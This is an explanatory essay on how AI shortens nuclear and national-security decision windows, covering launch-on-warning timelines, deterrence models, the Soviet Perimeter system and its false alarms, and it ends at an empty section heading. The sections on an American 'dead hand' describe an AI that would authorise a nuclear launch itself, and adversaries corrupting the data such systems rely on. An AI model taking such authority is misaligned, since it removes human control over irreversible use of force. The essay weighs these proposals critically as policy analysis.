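# How AI Shortens the Time for National Security Decisions, and What That Does to Planning and Crisis Stability

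## What a decision window is and what shortens it

In national security, a decision window is the time between learning of a threat and the moment when a useful response is no longer possible. The threat can be a missile in flight, troops gathering on a border, or a rival's weapon that will enter service in eight years. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to gather and sort information, choose targets, and speed up research. Some of these uses lengthen the window, and others shorten it.

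Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case and the source of much of the vocabulary. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect it to fail or to bring losses that outweigh the gains. Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on a secure second-strike force, which means nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and still be used to retaliate. Submarines on patrol are the usual example, because an enemy cannot easily find them. Missiles in underground silos are more vulnerable because they cannot move, an enemy knows where they are, and a large enough strike could destroy them on the ground. This vulnerability is the reason for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before the attacking warheads land.

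Launching on warning is an old idea. A 1968 US Strategic Air Command history, collected by the National Security Archive (2019), describes it as "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles. It entered official US war plans in the Carter and Reagan years. China may be moving the same way. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted China's growing interest in launching under attack, and Marshall Billingslea, a former US arms control envoy, told senators in December 2025 that Beijing was adopting a launch-on-warning posture, according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China's nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025).

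### From detection to launch

A launch on warning takes six steps: detection, verification, consultation, choice, transmission of the order and execution. These steps rely on nuclear command and control: the people, sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, it consists of as many as 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

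Infrared satellites first detect a launch from the heat of the rocket. Analysts then help verify the warning by asking whether an attack makes sense given the international situation and checking whether two sources that work on different physical principles, typically a satellite and a radar, agree. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes these checks. Consultation takes place on an emergency conference call. The president alone decides, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision. Staff then send a coded order, and the crews carry it out.

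Chambers and colleagues object to drawing the decision process as a straight line that ends in a launch. They argue that officials with any time to spare would go back and forth between working out what has happened and working out how to respond, and that the president could always decide to wait. They are right about most crises, but the straight line does fit the most hurried one, and it lets a reader count the minutes.

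### Thirty minutes, less the steps

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out what would have to happen in that time. Blair was a missile launch officer who later campaigned against launch on warning. The table follows his schedule.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What happens | Minutes used | Minutes left |
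|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Detection | A satellite registers the missile's hot plume | 1 | 29 |
| 1–4 | Verification | Warning teams report how confident they are | 3 | 26 |
| 4–9 | Consultation | Staff alert the president and connect advisers | 5 | 21 |
| 9–10 | Consultation | The head of US Strategic Command explains the threat and the options | 1 | 20 |
| 10–17 | Choice | The president deliberates | 7 | 13 |
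| 17–20 | Transmission | The president proves his or her identity; the Pentagon sends the order | 3 | 10 |
| 20–22 | Execution | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | 2 | 8 |
| 22–27 | Execution | The missiles leave their silos | 5 | 3 |
| 27–30 | | Russian warheads begin to land | 3 | 0 |

Ten minutes go before the choice and thirteen after it, which leaves seven.

The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts give the president less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, after allowing for the time needed to confirm that the attack is real. Blair's schedule suggests why the lower figure is plausible. Ground radars, the second kind of sensor, detect the missiles only between minute 10 and minute 15, when the president is already deliberating. A president who waited for the radars to finish would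 have two minutes left.

All of these are reconstructions from outside government. Chambers and colleagues had official access and wrote a classified annex, but their public text gives only "a limited number of minutes". A 1975 report from the RAND research institute, also in the National Security Archive's collection, provides a partial check on the last part of the schedule. It put the time from a president's decision to missiles at high altitude at about seven minutes. In Blair's version, the first missiles leave their silos five minutes after the decision and the last ones after ten, so the two roughly agree.

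At minute 17, the president loses the chance to fire the silo missiles before warheads hit them, but keeps the rest of the arsenal. In the same schedule, US submarines begin firing at minutes 35 to 40, and bombers release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the attack began. Chambers and colleagues add that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. They say the pressure to use it would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. But they acknowledge that a president who feared the attack would kill the national leadership, or cut its links to the forces, might feel rushed even with every submarine safe at sea.

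The length of a decision window depends on which response a leader thinks is necessary, so the seven-minute figure applies only to a particular response to a particular attack.

### An illustration with different numbers

In Blair's schedule, the steps other than the choice take 23 minutes in total, including the three minutes at the end. The time left for the choice is therefore the missile's flight time minus 23 minutes. The illustrative cases below use invented round numbers for the changes and hold every other step fixed.

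| Case | Flight time | All other steps | Left for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Software cuts assessment by 3 minutes | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Software saves 3 minutes, but staff spend 5 checking its output | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Missile arrives in 12 minutes | 12 | 23 | none (11 short) |
| Missile arrives in 12 minutes and software saves 3 | 12 | 20 | none (8 short) |

A missile that arrives in 12 minutes instead of 30 takes 18 minutes from the decision window, far more than the software saves. The briefing would end two minutes before impact. Real staffs would hurry or skip steps, and verification is one of the few steps they could skip.

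The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of missiles from submarines near the US coast at about 15 minutes. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated what submarine missiles could do if launched on low, flat paths. The flight would last about as long as silo missiles need to launch or bombers need to escape. The missiles of the time could have attacked bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, but hardened targets such as silos would have required a new, manoeuvring warhead. Very short flights therefore mainly threaten bombers and, by the same reasoning, leaders in an unprotected capital.

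Late detection can also take minutes off the start of a decision window. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast to go undetected for their whole flight. Chambers and colleagues similarly argue that existing warning sensors may not give timely warning of advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles.

### Where AI adds time and where it takes time away

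AI does not change how fast a missile flies. It acts on the other terms of the sum.

AI could give leaders more time to decide by speeding up their own side's analysis. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or summarises information and options for a human who decides. Chambers and colleagues found one under development for the president's nuclear conferences, which until then had relied on voice and video calls. Newer systems of this type can include a large language model, an AI system trained on text that can answer questions, reason in writing and act as an adviser or player. Within the half hour, however, the possible saving is modest. If software made verification and the briefing instantaneous, the president would gain four minutes. Most of the remaining delay before the choice comes from getting people on the line. Spotting preparations for an attack hours or days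 before any launch would save more time. Chambers and colleagues recommend better warning of such preparations so that officials can start developing options earlier.

More analysis also gives decision-makers more to check. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) presented technology and regional experts with a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan, in a workshop less structured than a wargame. When the organisers offered an AI assistant that could propose military options, the experts wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its answers with those of the people in the room. Those checks took time. One workshop cannot establish how a real cabinet would behave, but it gives reason to doubt that faster software automatically leads to faster or calmer decisions.

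The same workshop considered a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest by Chinese security forces. Officials might suspect a forgery but still face public demand for an immediate answer. In this case, AI makes verification take longer and brings the political deadline forward, which leaves officials less time to decide.

Chivvis and Kavanagh thought that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could be strong in a group short of time. A leader who gains three minutes from software and then approves its first recommendation has not used them to think. Human control, meaning that a person rather than a machine makes the decision to use force, can then become a formality.

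An opponent's speed also shortens the window. On 23 November 2026 *The New York Times* published a review of more than 100 Chinese civilian and military studies. In one of them, two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing suggested that AI could cut the US nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, a figure that Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* also examines. Deciding faster would give the United States more room within its own window but shorten China's. If US forces could find Chinese missiles and decide to strike them within a minute or two, Chinese leaders would have less time to move the missiles, fire them or work out what was happening.

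This is a fear about the future. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones, and contains no official statement from Beijing. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that AI in US nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" for now. The Pentagon is focusing its AI effort on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Those uses can still affect a nuclear decision, because they shape what leaders believe before any warning arrives.

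### Three scales of time

The shortest decision windows last minutes, but planning also covers longer periods. A planning horizon is how far ahead a plan extends. The near term runs from hours to one year, the medium term from one to ten years, and the long term beyond ten years.

A crisis can last from minutes to days. Chambers and colleagues distinguish decision windows of minutes from those of hours or a few days, and they think the longer windows are more likely. Their main example is a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon. There is no fixed deadline for responding, but waiting is risky because the enemy may strike again or entrench itself, and allies may lose resolve.

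Leaders acting in haste may rely on a false or incomplete picture, or they may fail to act while action would still help. The first error can produce escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Escalation is inadvertent when a deliberate act escalates a conflict in a way its author did not intend. For example, Chambers and colleagues describe a US nuclear strike that is meant to do limited damage and restore deterrence but kills large numbers of civilians and brings on a much bigger enemy attack.

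Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when both fear war. Without it, leaders may be tempted to launch a pre-emptive attack, a strike made because they believe the enemy is about to attack. Whether shorter decision windows strengthen that temptation is a question for deterrence theory.

New threats develop over months to years. The window opens when intelligence agencies learn of a rival's programme and closes when it is too late to have a response ready. The steps are the same as in a launch decision, but governments act through budgets and contracts. For example, US officials knew by 2019 that rivals were developing manoeuvring high-speed weapons, yet Chambers and colleagues thought that the sensors needed to detect and track them were "many years from fruition". China's arsenal is another example. It has about 620 warheads now, and the Pentagon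 estimates, according to Clubic, that it will have about 1,000 by 2030. AI shortens this window if it speeds up a rival's research, because the new weapon arrives sooner, and lengthens it if it helps analysts notice the programme earlier. Over these timescales, a government may be tempted to launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

Weapons programmes belong to the long term because they take decades, and choices made in them are hard to revisit. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said in Defense Daily's *Correll Confident In 'Graceful Transition' From Minuteman III To Sentinel* that the Minuteman III, the missile now in US silos, "was designed for a decade" and has served for nearly six. *STRATCOM* (Salem, 2026) reports that its replacement is part of an overhaul of the whole nuclear force, which Correll called a "once-in-every-other-generation"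 effort.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, examines how faster research could affect a choice of this kind. The twelve planned Columbia-class submarines are meant to be the most secure part of the American second-strike force, and their value depends on staying hidden for decades after the navy has settled on the design. If by 2030 AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, the ten years to 2040 would bring a century's worth of advances at the old pace, before the last of the submarines had made its first deployment. The tenfold rate is an assumption, and the paper avoids predicting dates.

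## What deterrence theory says about having less time

Since the 1950s, deterrence theorists have worried that two countries could fight a nuclear war neither wanted because each feared that the other was about to strike. The economist Thomas Schelling named the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND research institute that asks whether each side's fear can increase the other's even when both reason well. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

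Schelling (1980) found that whether a small risk grows in this way depends on how the two people make decisions. He first assumed that both reasoned clearly, but that each side had a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, misjudgement or an accidental launch, and that both sides knew both figures. He set the value of peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack at −0.5. If each side had a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both still did best to hold back, and the risk did not grow. At 80% each, both attacked. At 80% for one side and 20% for the other, the steadier side attacked in self-defence, and its opponent, foreseeing this, attacked too. Worrying about the other side's worries added nothing to the danger until either side's chance of attacking irrationally passed 50%, when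 war became certain.

The result changes if the householder and the burglar each become more likely to fire as they get more frightened, because each man's fear then raises the danger for both. A government can behave like this even if no member panics, because more members may vote to attack as an enemy attack seems more likely. Warning systems that make mistakes can set off the same spiral, even when both sides are calm.

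### How sure a leader would have to be

A small example shows where time enters the calculation. Countries A and B are in a crisis, and each must choose whether to strike or wait without knowing what the other will do. The figures are illustrative results for A, and they are negative because any war is a loss compared with peace.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 | −100 |
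| **A strikes** | −60 | −80 |

Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will strike. If A waits, its average result is −100p. If A strikes, its average result is −80p − 60(1 − p), which simplifies to −60 − 20p. Striking is the better choice when

−60 − 20p > −100p, or p > 0.75.

To justify striking, A would have to be more than 75% sure that B would strike. Schelling's general formula gives the same figure by comparing two mistakes. If A strikes when B would have waited, A ends up 60 worse off than if it had waited. If A waits and B strikes, A ends up 20 worse off than if it had struck. A should therefore strike only if the odds of an attack are better than 60 to 20, or three to one.

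Now change only the result of waiting while B strikes, and leave everything else alone.

| A's forces | Result if A waits and B strikes | Cost of wrongly waiting | A strikes only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −100 | 20 | 75% |
| Vulnerable: A would lose them | −160 | 80 | about 43% |
| Able to survive and retaliate | −85 | 5 | about 92% |

Time pressure matters most when a country's forces are vulnerable. A country that relies on silo missiles has a strong reason to act on weak evidence, while one with submarines at sea loses little by letting the decision window pass.

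When one side's forces are vulnerable, both sides are in danger. Suppose A's forces are exposed, B's are secure, and A comes to see a 50% chance of attack. That is above A's threshold of 43%, so A will strike. If B can follow A's reasoning, it will expect an attack with near certainty, which is above B's threshold of 92%, so B will strike too. On this logic, American leaders have a selfish reason to care whether China thinks its missiles are safe. Schelling likewise argued that a country may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

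The calculation runs on what leaders believe, which may be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that fear of an AI-assisted first strike could make states quick on the trigger in a crisis even if the fear had no basis. (Whether AI will ever be able to find submarines is a matter for long-range forecasts.)

The Cold War offers a real case of mutual fear. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with former Soviet defence officials as the Soviet Union was ending. Almost all of the officials had thought that the United States was preparing a first strike. For years the Soviet high command wanted a pre-emptive option in response, and Brezhnev did not renounce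 it until 1980. American war plans also contained a pre-emptive option, for use on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack. Memories recorded years later are imperfect evidence, but the fear and the plans appear to have lasted for decades without producing the war that one might predict from a hasty reading of Schelling.

### What the two-by-two table leaves out

A crisis can be stable even when there is an advantage in striking first. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) built games that are completely stable even though the side that strikes first does better in a war. He identified four general conditions that together guarantee stability, and concluded that theorists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages. The example above is a mild case of this, since A would always rather strike first than be attacked by B, but still waits unless it thinks an attack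 is quite likely.

The table also omits most of what leaders do in a crisis. They can concede the point in dispute, offer terms, put forces on alert, or wait an hour and look again. A short decision window may do some of its harm by removing these choices, leaving leaders with little more than the options in the table.

Another way to treat the problem is to ask how much a country would have to gain from a first strike to make it worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about competition to build advanced AI, gives a formula for this as a comparison case:

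V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is a loss the attacker suffers whether or not the strike succeeds. V* is the gain at which attacking and waiting are equally good for the attacker. If D is 100 and I is zero, V* is about 11 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, 100 at 50%, and 900 at 10%. A secure second-strike force pushes π towards zero, which raises V* above any gain the attacker could expect.

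However, the formula assumes that a country is safe if it waits. That is reasonable when both arsenals are secure and both governments know it, but the assumption fails in a crisis when each side fears the other. The formula is therefore better at explaining why countries don't attack out of ambition than why one might attack out of fear.

Some theorists argue that danger keeps the peace. Schelling thought that the probability of accidental war rises in a crisis, and that a government aware of this has a reason not to start a crisis. He called this kind of pressure a threat that leaves something to chance. Similarly, in the formal model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically lowers the probability of conventional war. If so, shorter decision windows could make crises rarer but each one more dangerous.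 Theory cannot settle which effect is larger. Because surviving one round of Russian roulette teaches a person very little about whether the game is safe, as Schelling noted, a run of peaceful years would not settle it either.

### What a few minutes of checking can buy

Time also affects p, the estimated probability that an attack is coming. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows by how much. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

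Suppose that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of the periods when there is no attack. A period could be a day. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack is

0.99 × prior / (0.99 × prior + 0.001 × (1 − prior)),

where the prior is the probability that leaders gave to an attack before the alarm sounded.

In quiet times, the prior probability of an attack in a given period might be 1 in 10,000. Out of a million such periods, 100 would contain an attack, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 periods. Only about 9% of the alarms (99 of roughly 1,100) would be real.

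In a severe crisis, leaders might put the prior at 5%. A million periods would then contain 50,000 attacks. The sensor would catch 49,500 of them and give 950 false alarms, so an alarm would now mean a 98% chance of attack. With the same sensor, the chance is higher only because the prior is higher, and the prior is a judgement about the enemy's intentions that no instrument can measure.

Now add a second, independent check that is right 99% of the time, both when there is an attack and when there is none.

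| | Before the alarm | After the alarm | Second check finds no attack | Second check confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet times | 0.01% | about 9% | about 0.1% | about 91% |
| Severe crisis | 5% | about 98% | about 34% | over 99.9% |

A 98% chance of attack is above all three thresholds worked out earlier, so even a country with secure forces would strike. The negative second check lowers the chance to 34%, which is below all three, so even a country with vulnerable forces would wait. The same alarm would therefore lead to opposite decisions depending on whether leaders had time for the second check. A third negative check of the same quality would lower the chance to about 0.5%.

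The second check is worth this much only if it is independent. If both results depend on the same satellite feed or the same faulty software, they will tend to be wrong together, so their agreement will be little evidence that either is right. A program that reads the satellite data faster than an analyst therefore cannot replace the radar, but it helps by leaving more time for the radar to report.

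AI could do more good earlier, when leaders are forming their view of the situation. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, gives the example of the Soviet freighter *Aleksandrovsk*. In 1962 US intelligence had pictures of the ship loading at a northern naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later pictures of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two sets of pictures until January 1963. Before then, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that linked the pictures in October would have warned them that an attack could be far more dangerous than they thought.

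Governments also have to decide how much evidence of an attack they need before they retaliate. Schelling found that this decision can create a spiral even when both sides reason calmly. For a given budget, a warning system that misses fewer attacks will raise more false alarms. As an attack seems more likely, each side sensibly accepts less evidence. That makes each side more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other good reason to lower its own standard. Both end up worse off than if they had left their systems less sensitive. In one symmetrical version of Schelling's model, the best agreement is for neither side to have a warning system.

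Such a bargain would be hard to enforce because inspectors can count radars but cannot observe the important settings, such as how long a president intends to wait before feeling sure. Schelling thought it more practical to improve the equipment on both sides, with the richer country perhaps paying for the poorer one. Even then, he warned, some improvements would lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms. Better sensors and faster software can therefore make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on how governments change their rules for acting on the information.

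### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

Another response to a short decision window is to arrange retaliation in advance, so that nobody has to order it before the missiles land. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, described the system with the help of Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had worked on it. It entered service in 1985 and stayed mostly dormant unless a senior official switched it on in a crisis. Once it was on, seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the links worked and no further sign of attack appeared for a time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority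 to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That officer could then launch command missiles, which would fly over the country and radio orders to the surviving weapons.

According to its designers, Perimeter was meant to slow Soviet leaders down. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". American Pershing II missiles had arrived in West Germany in December 1983, and planners in Moscow expected 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. With Perimeter switched on, leaders who saw an ambiguous signal could wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, the system would stand down.

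This is a good argument within deterrence theory. Guaranteed retaliation makes waiting less dangerous, which raises the threshold for a strike. Waiting also improves the evidence, since explosions on one's own territory are much easier to confirm than launches thousands of kilometres away. The argument may also explain why Moscow kept the system secret, since a secret system can reassure its owners even though it cannot deter an enemy. The United States relied on people to meet a similar need. From 1961 to 1990 it kept aircraft aloft whose crews could order a launch if the ground command posts were destroyed, and it told the Soviets about them.

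The favourable account comes largely from people who built or served the system, though, and former officials disagree about whether the Soviets deployed a fully automatic trigger. In the interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published, General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored one and stopped work because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the Soviets had deployed one, for use only in a crisis. Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected every design without a human in it. Even in Yarynich's account, the human might be a junior officer alone in a bunker with a checklist and every sign that his country had just been destroyed. Yarynich could not say whether he would have launched. Analysts at RAND count a false indication from Perimeter among three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

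The best-known American proposal goes further. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were causing "attack-time compression" and might leave a president with six minutes at most. They offered four ways out:

- a much stronger second-strike force, able to absorb a surprise attack before the president decides;
- better warning of enemy preparations, joined to a policy of pre-emptive attack;
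- missiles placed close to Russia or China, to shorten those countries' time as well and push them into arms control talks;
- an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and direct the forces.

The payoff example counts against two of these. A declared policy of pre-emption would make an enemy think a strike was more likely, and missiles near its borders would make waiting more dangerous. Either would bring the enemy closer to striking first. Lowther and McGiffin cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as proof that shared danger can lead to agreement. The treaty is a fair example, but the Pershing missiles that helped produce it also created Moscow's 10-to-15-minute problem.

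Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, described the AI system in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would review many possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president during an attack of the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming strike to a response and authorise the launch itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy.

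The two systems share a nickname but act at different points in an attack. Perimeter, as its designers described it, waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, while the American system in automatic mode would act when it detected incoming weapons, before any had landed. A false radar alarm could therefore set off the American system but would not have set off Perimeter.

### For and against handing over the decision

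The strongest part of the American proposal is the peacetime planning. Lowther and McGiffin observe that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would first have to choose a response during an attack. A choice made over several days with advisers may well be better than one made in a few minutes on the way to a bunker. But peacetime planning would bring the same benefit in manual mode, or with no AI at all.

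The case for automatic mode rests more on credibility. An enemy might hope that a president would lose the will to retaliate once retaliation could save nobody. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes the reasoning that a machine that always responds removes this hope and the temptation to test a leader's resolve. The idea goes back to Schelling's thought experiment about a little black box that could randomly start a war at any moment until the other side gave in. But Johnson also cites research on revenge suggesting that people readily retaliate even when they have nothing to gain. If enemies already expect that, automation adds little to deterrence. Surveys can at least test whether people find an automated threat more believable.

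Any such gain has to be weighed against the risk of launching when there is no attack. Suppose a government leaves an automatic system on for a 30-day crisis, using the illustrative sensor from earlier with its 0.1% rate of false alarms. If the system acts on that sensor alone, the chance of a false launch over the month is about 3%. Requiring an independent second check that is wrong 1% of the time reduces that chance to about 0.03%. Lowther and McGiffin want safeguards of this sort. In their design, several different kinds of algorithms must agree, and a human steps in if they do not. But different algorithms reading the same corrupted data could all make the same mistake.

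O'Brien worries most about corrupted data. An enemy would have good reason to feed false signals to American sensors before a war, and during one it would attack the satellites and communication links that carry the true ones. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed to a computer's mastery of the board game Go, but O'Brien notes that a Go player always knows where the stones are. He also doubted that computers would judge an ambiguous crisis better than people. That doubt carries less weight now than in 2019, because AI has improved so much. A more capable system might notice some kinds of tampering, but it still could not recover a warning that never reached it.

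Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, answered that critics were holding machines to a standard of perfection that people do not meet. Humans suffer from stress, bias and groupthink, and layers of safeguards have kept their mistakes from causing a nuclear war. AI would need the same safeguards. The comparison is partly fair, but one of the existing safeguards is a person with the authority to wait, and automatic mode removes that person.

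Rendall and colleagues grant that delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational. Schelling's work gives this view some support, since calm players escape the spiral that nervous ones create, so a system that did not panic would remove one cause of war. But the spiral between warning systems would remain, because it arises even between perfectly rational players. Each does what is best for itself given the other's settings, and two flawless machines could do this very quickly.

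Rendall and colleagues also object that AI systems progress unevenly and can miss things that people grasp at once. The systems learn partly from human data and may absorb human biases, and adversaries can manipulate them. The paper cites the strategist Kenneth Payne's argument that a machine programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. It also suggests that automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. These states are the most likely to have vulnerable forces, and so have the lowest threshold for a strike.

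Two objections to automating these decisions concern responsibility rather than accuracy, so a more reliable machine would not meet them. O'Brien argues that a computer cannot be held responsible for a decision to kill millions of people and so must not make it. Johnson adds that full automation would violate the just war requirement that a proper authority decide on war. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

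### Forces that can wait

If speed is so valuable because forces are vulnerable, the most direct remedy is to make them less vulnerable. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted strategic forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. A government with such forces can respond to an alarm by investigating it more closely.

O'Brien thinks the United States is already largely in this position, because some of its missile submarines are always at sea. He also disputes how much difference the new Russian weapons make. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning, although they will know less about where it is going. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast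 have been a serious danger to Washington for decades. If O'Brien is right, the window has shrunk much less than Lowther and McGiffin claim. They are more persuasive on the narrower danger of an undetected strike that kills the leadership, which submarines at sea cannot prevent.

Reducing the number of weapons on alert does not by itself make them more secure. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) examined cutting each side's high-alert warheads to about 500. It found that the cut would not lower the risk of a launch on a false alarm, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike. In the payoff example, the cut would leave the loss from waiting, and therefore the threshold, almost unchanged.

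The first option Lowther and McGiffin listed was a stronger second-strike force. They acknowledged that this might mean replacing silo missiles with ones that move by road or rail, a radical change to a modernisation programme already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. It would also mean accepting that many Americans could die before the president decided on a response, which is hard for a government to say publicly. But launching silo missiles on warning would not stop the incoming warheads either.

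Secure weapons still need somebody alive to command them. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, duplicate communication links, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in mid-air to stay up longer. A government could also give each submarine a letter of last resort, with sealed orders for the captain to open if the government no longer exists. The letter serves part of Perimeter's purpose without relying on sensors that could be misread, but it leaves the final act to an officer who may know very little about what has happened. The Institute for Law & AI expects that states might delegate launch authority further down the chain of command if they came to fear AI-enabled assassination of their leaders. An enemy could then gain less by killing one person, and the president would have less need to hurry, but more people would be able to start a nuclear war by mistake.

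## Past false alarms and automated accidents

Four times between 1979 and 1995, American or Russian officers had only minutes to decide whether a missile warning was real. In the two American cases, the sensors worked correctly, but equipment later in the warning system produced the false warning. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported missiles that did not exist. In 1995, Russian radar correctly tracked a real rocket, but the radar crew did not know what it was.

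The times available in the table are approximate flight times for the weapons that officers thought they were seeing.

| Alarm | What the screens showed | Minutes available | Minutes taken to judge it false | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | More than 200 missiles from submarines | about 15 | under 6 | Working satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Two missiles from submarines, then many more | about 15 | 2–3 | Sensors showed nothing, and command posts saw different numbers |
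| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | One missile from the United States, then four more | about 30 | under 5 for a first judgement, about 23 for certainty | Radar never picked up any missiles |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | One rocket resembling a US submarine missile | 15 or less | about 8 (weakly sourced) | The rocket was going to land outside Russia |

### The simulated attack of 1979

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet attack appeared on the screens of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. The same picture went to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and silo missiles. Officers at those two command posts also received some sensor data directly, and within 60 seconds they saw that it did not match NORAD's picture. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no matching launches,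 and the radars showed no submarine missiles. An emergency conference declared the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The main official account is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), in which Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter.

By then the White House was involved. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with news of 250 missiles, and that a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was a minute from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates had the story second-hand. If it is right, the doubts that officers formed within a minute took longer than that to reach Brzezinski.

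NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. Many accounts blame a technician for loading the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote four months after the alarm that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for one. After the alarm it got a $16 million test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

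### The faulty chip of 1980

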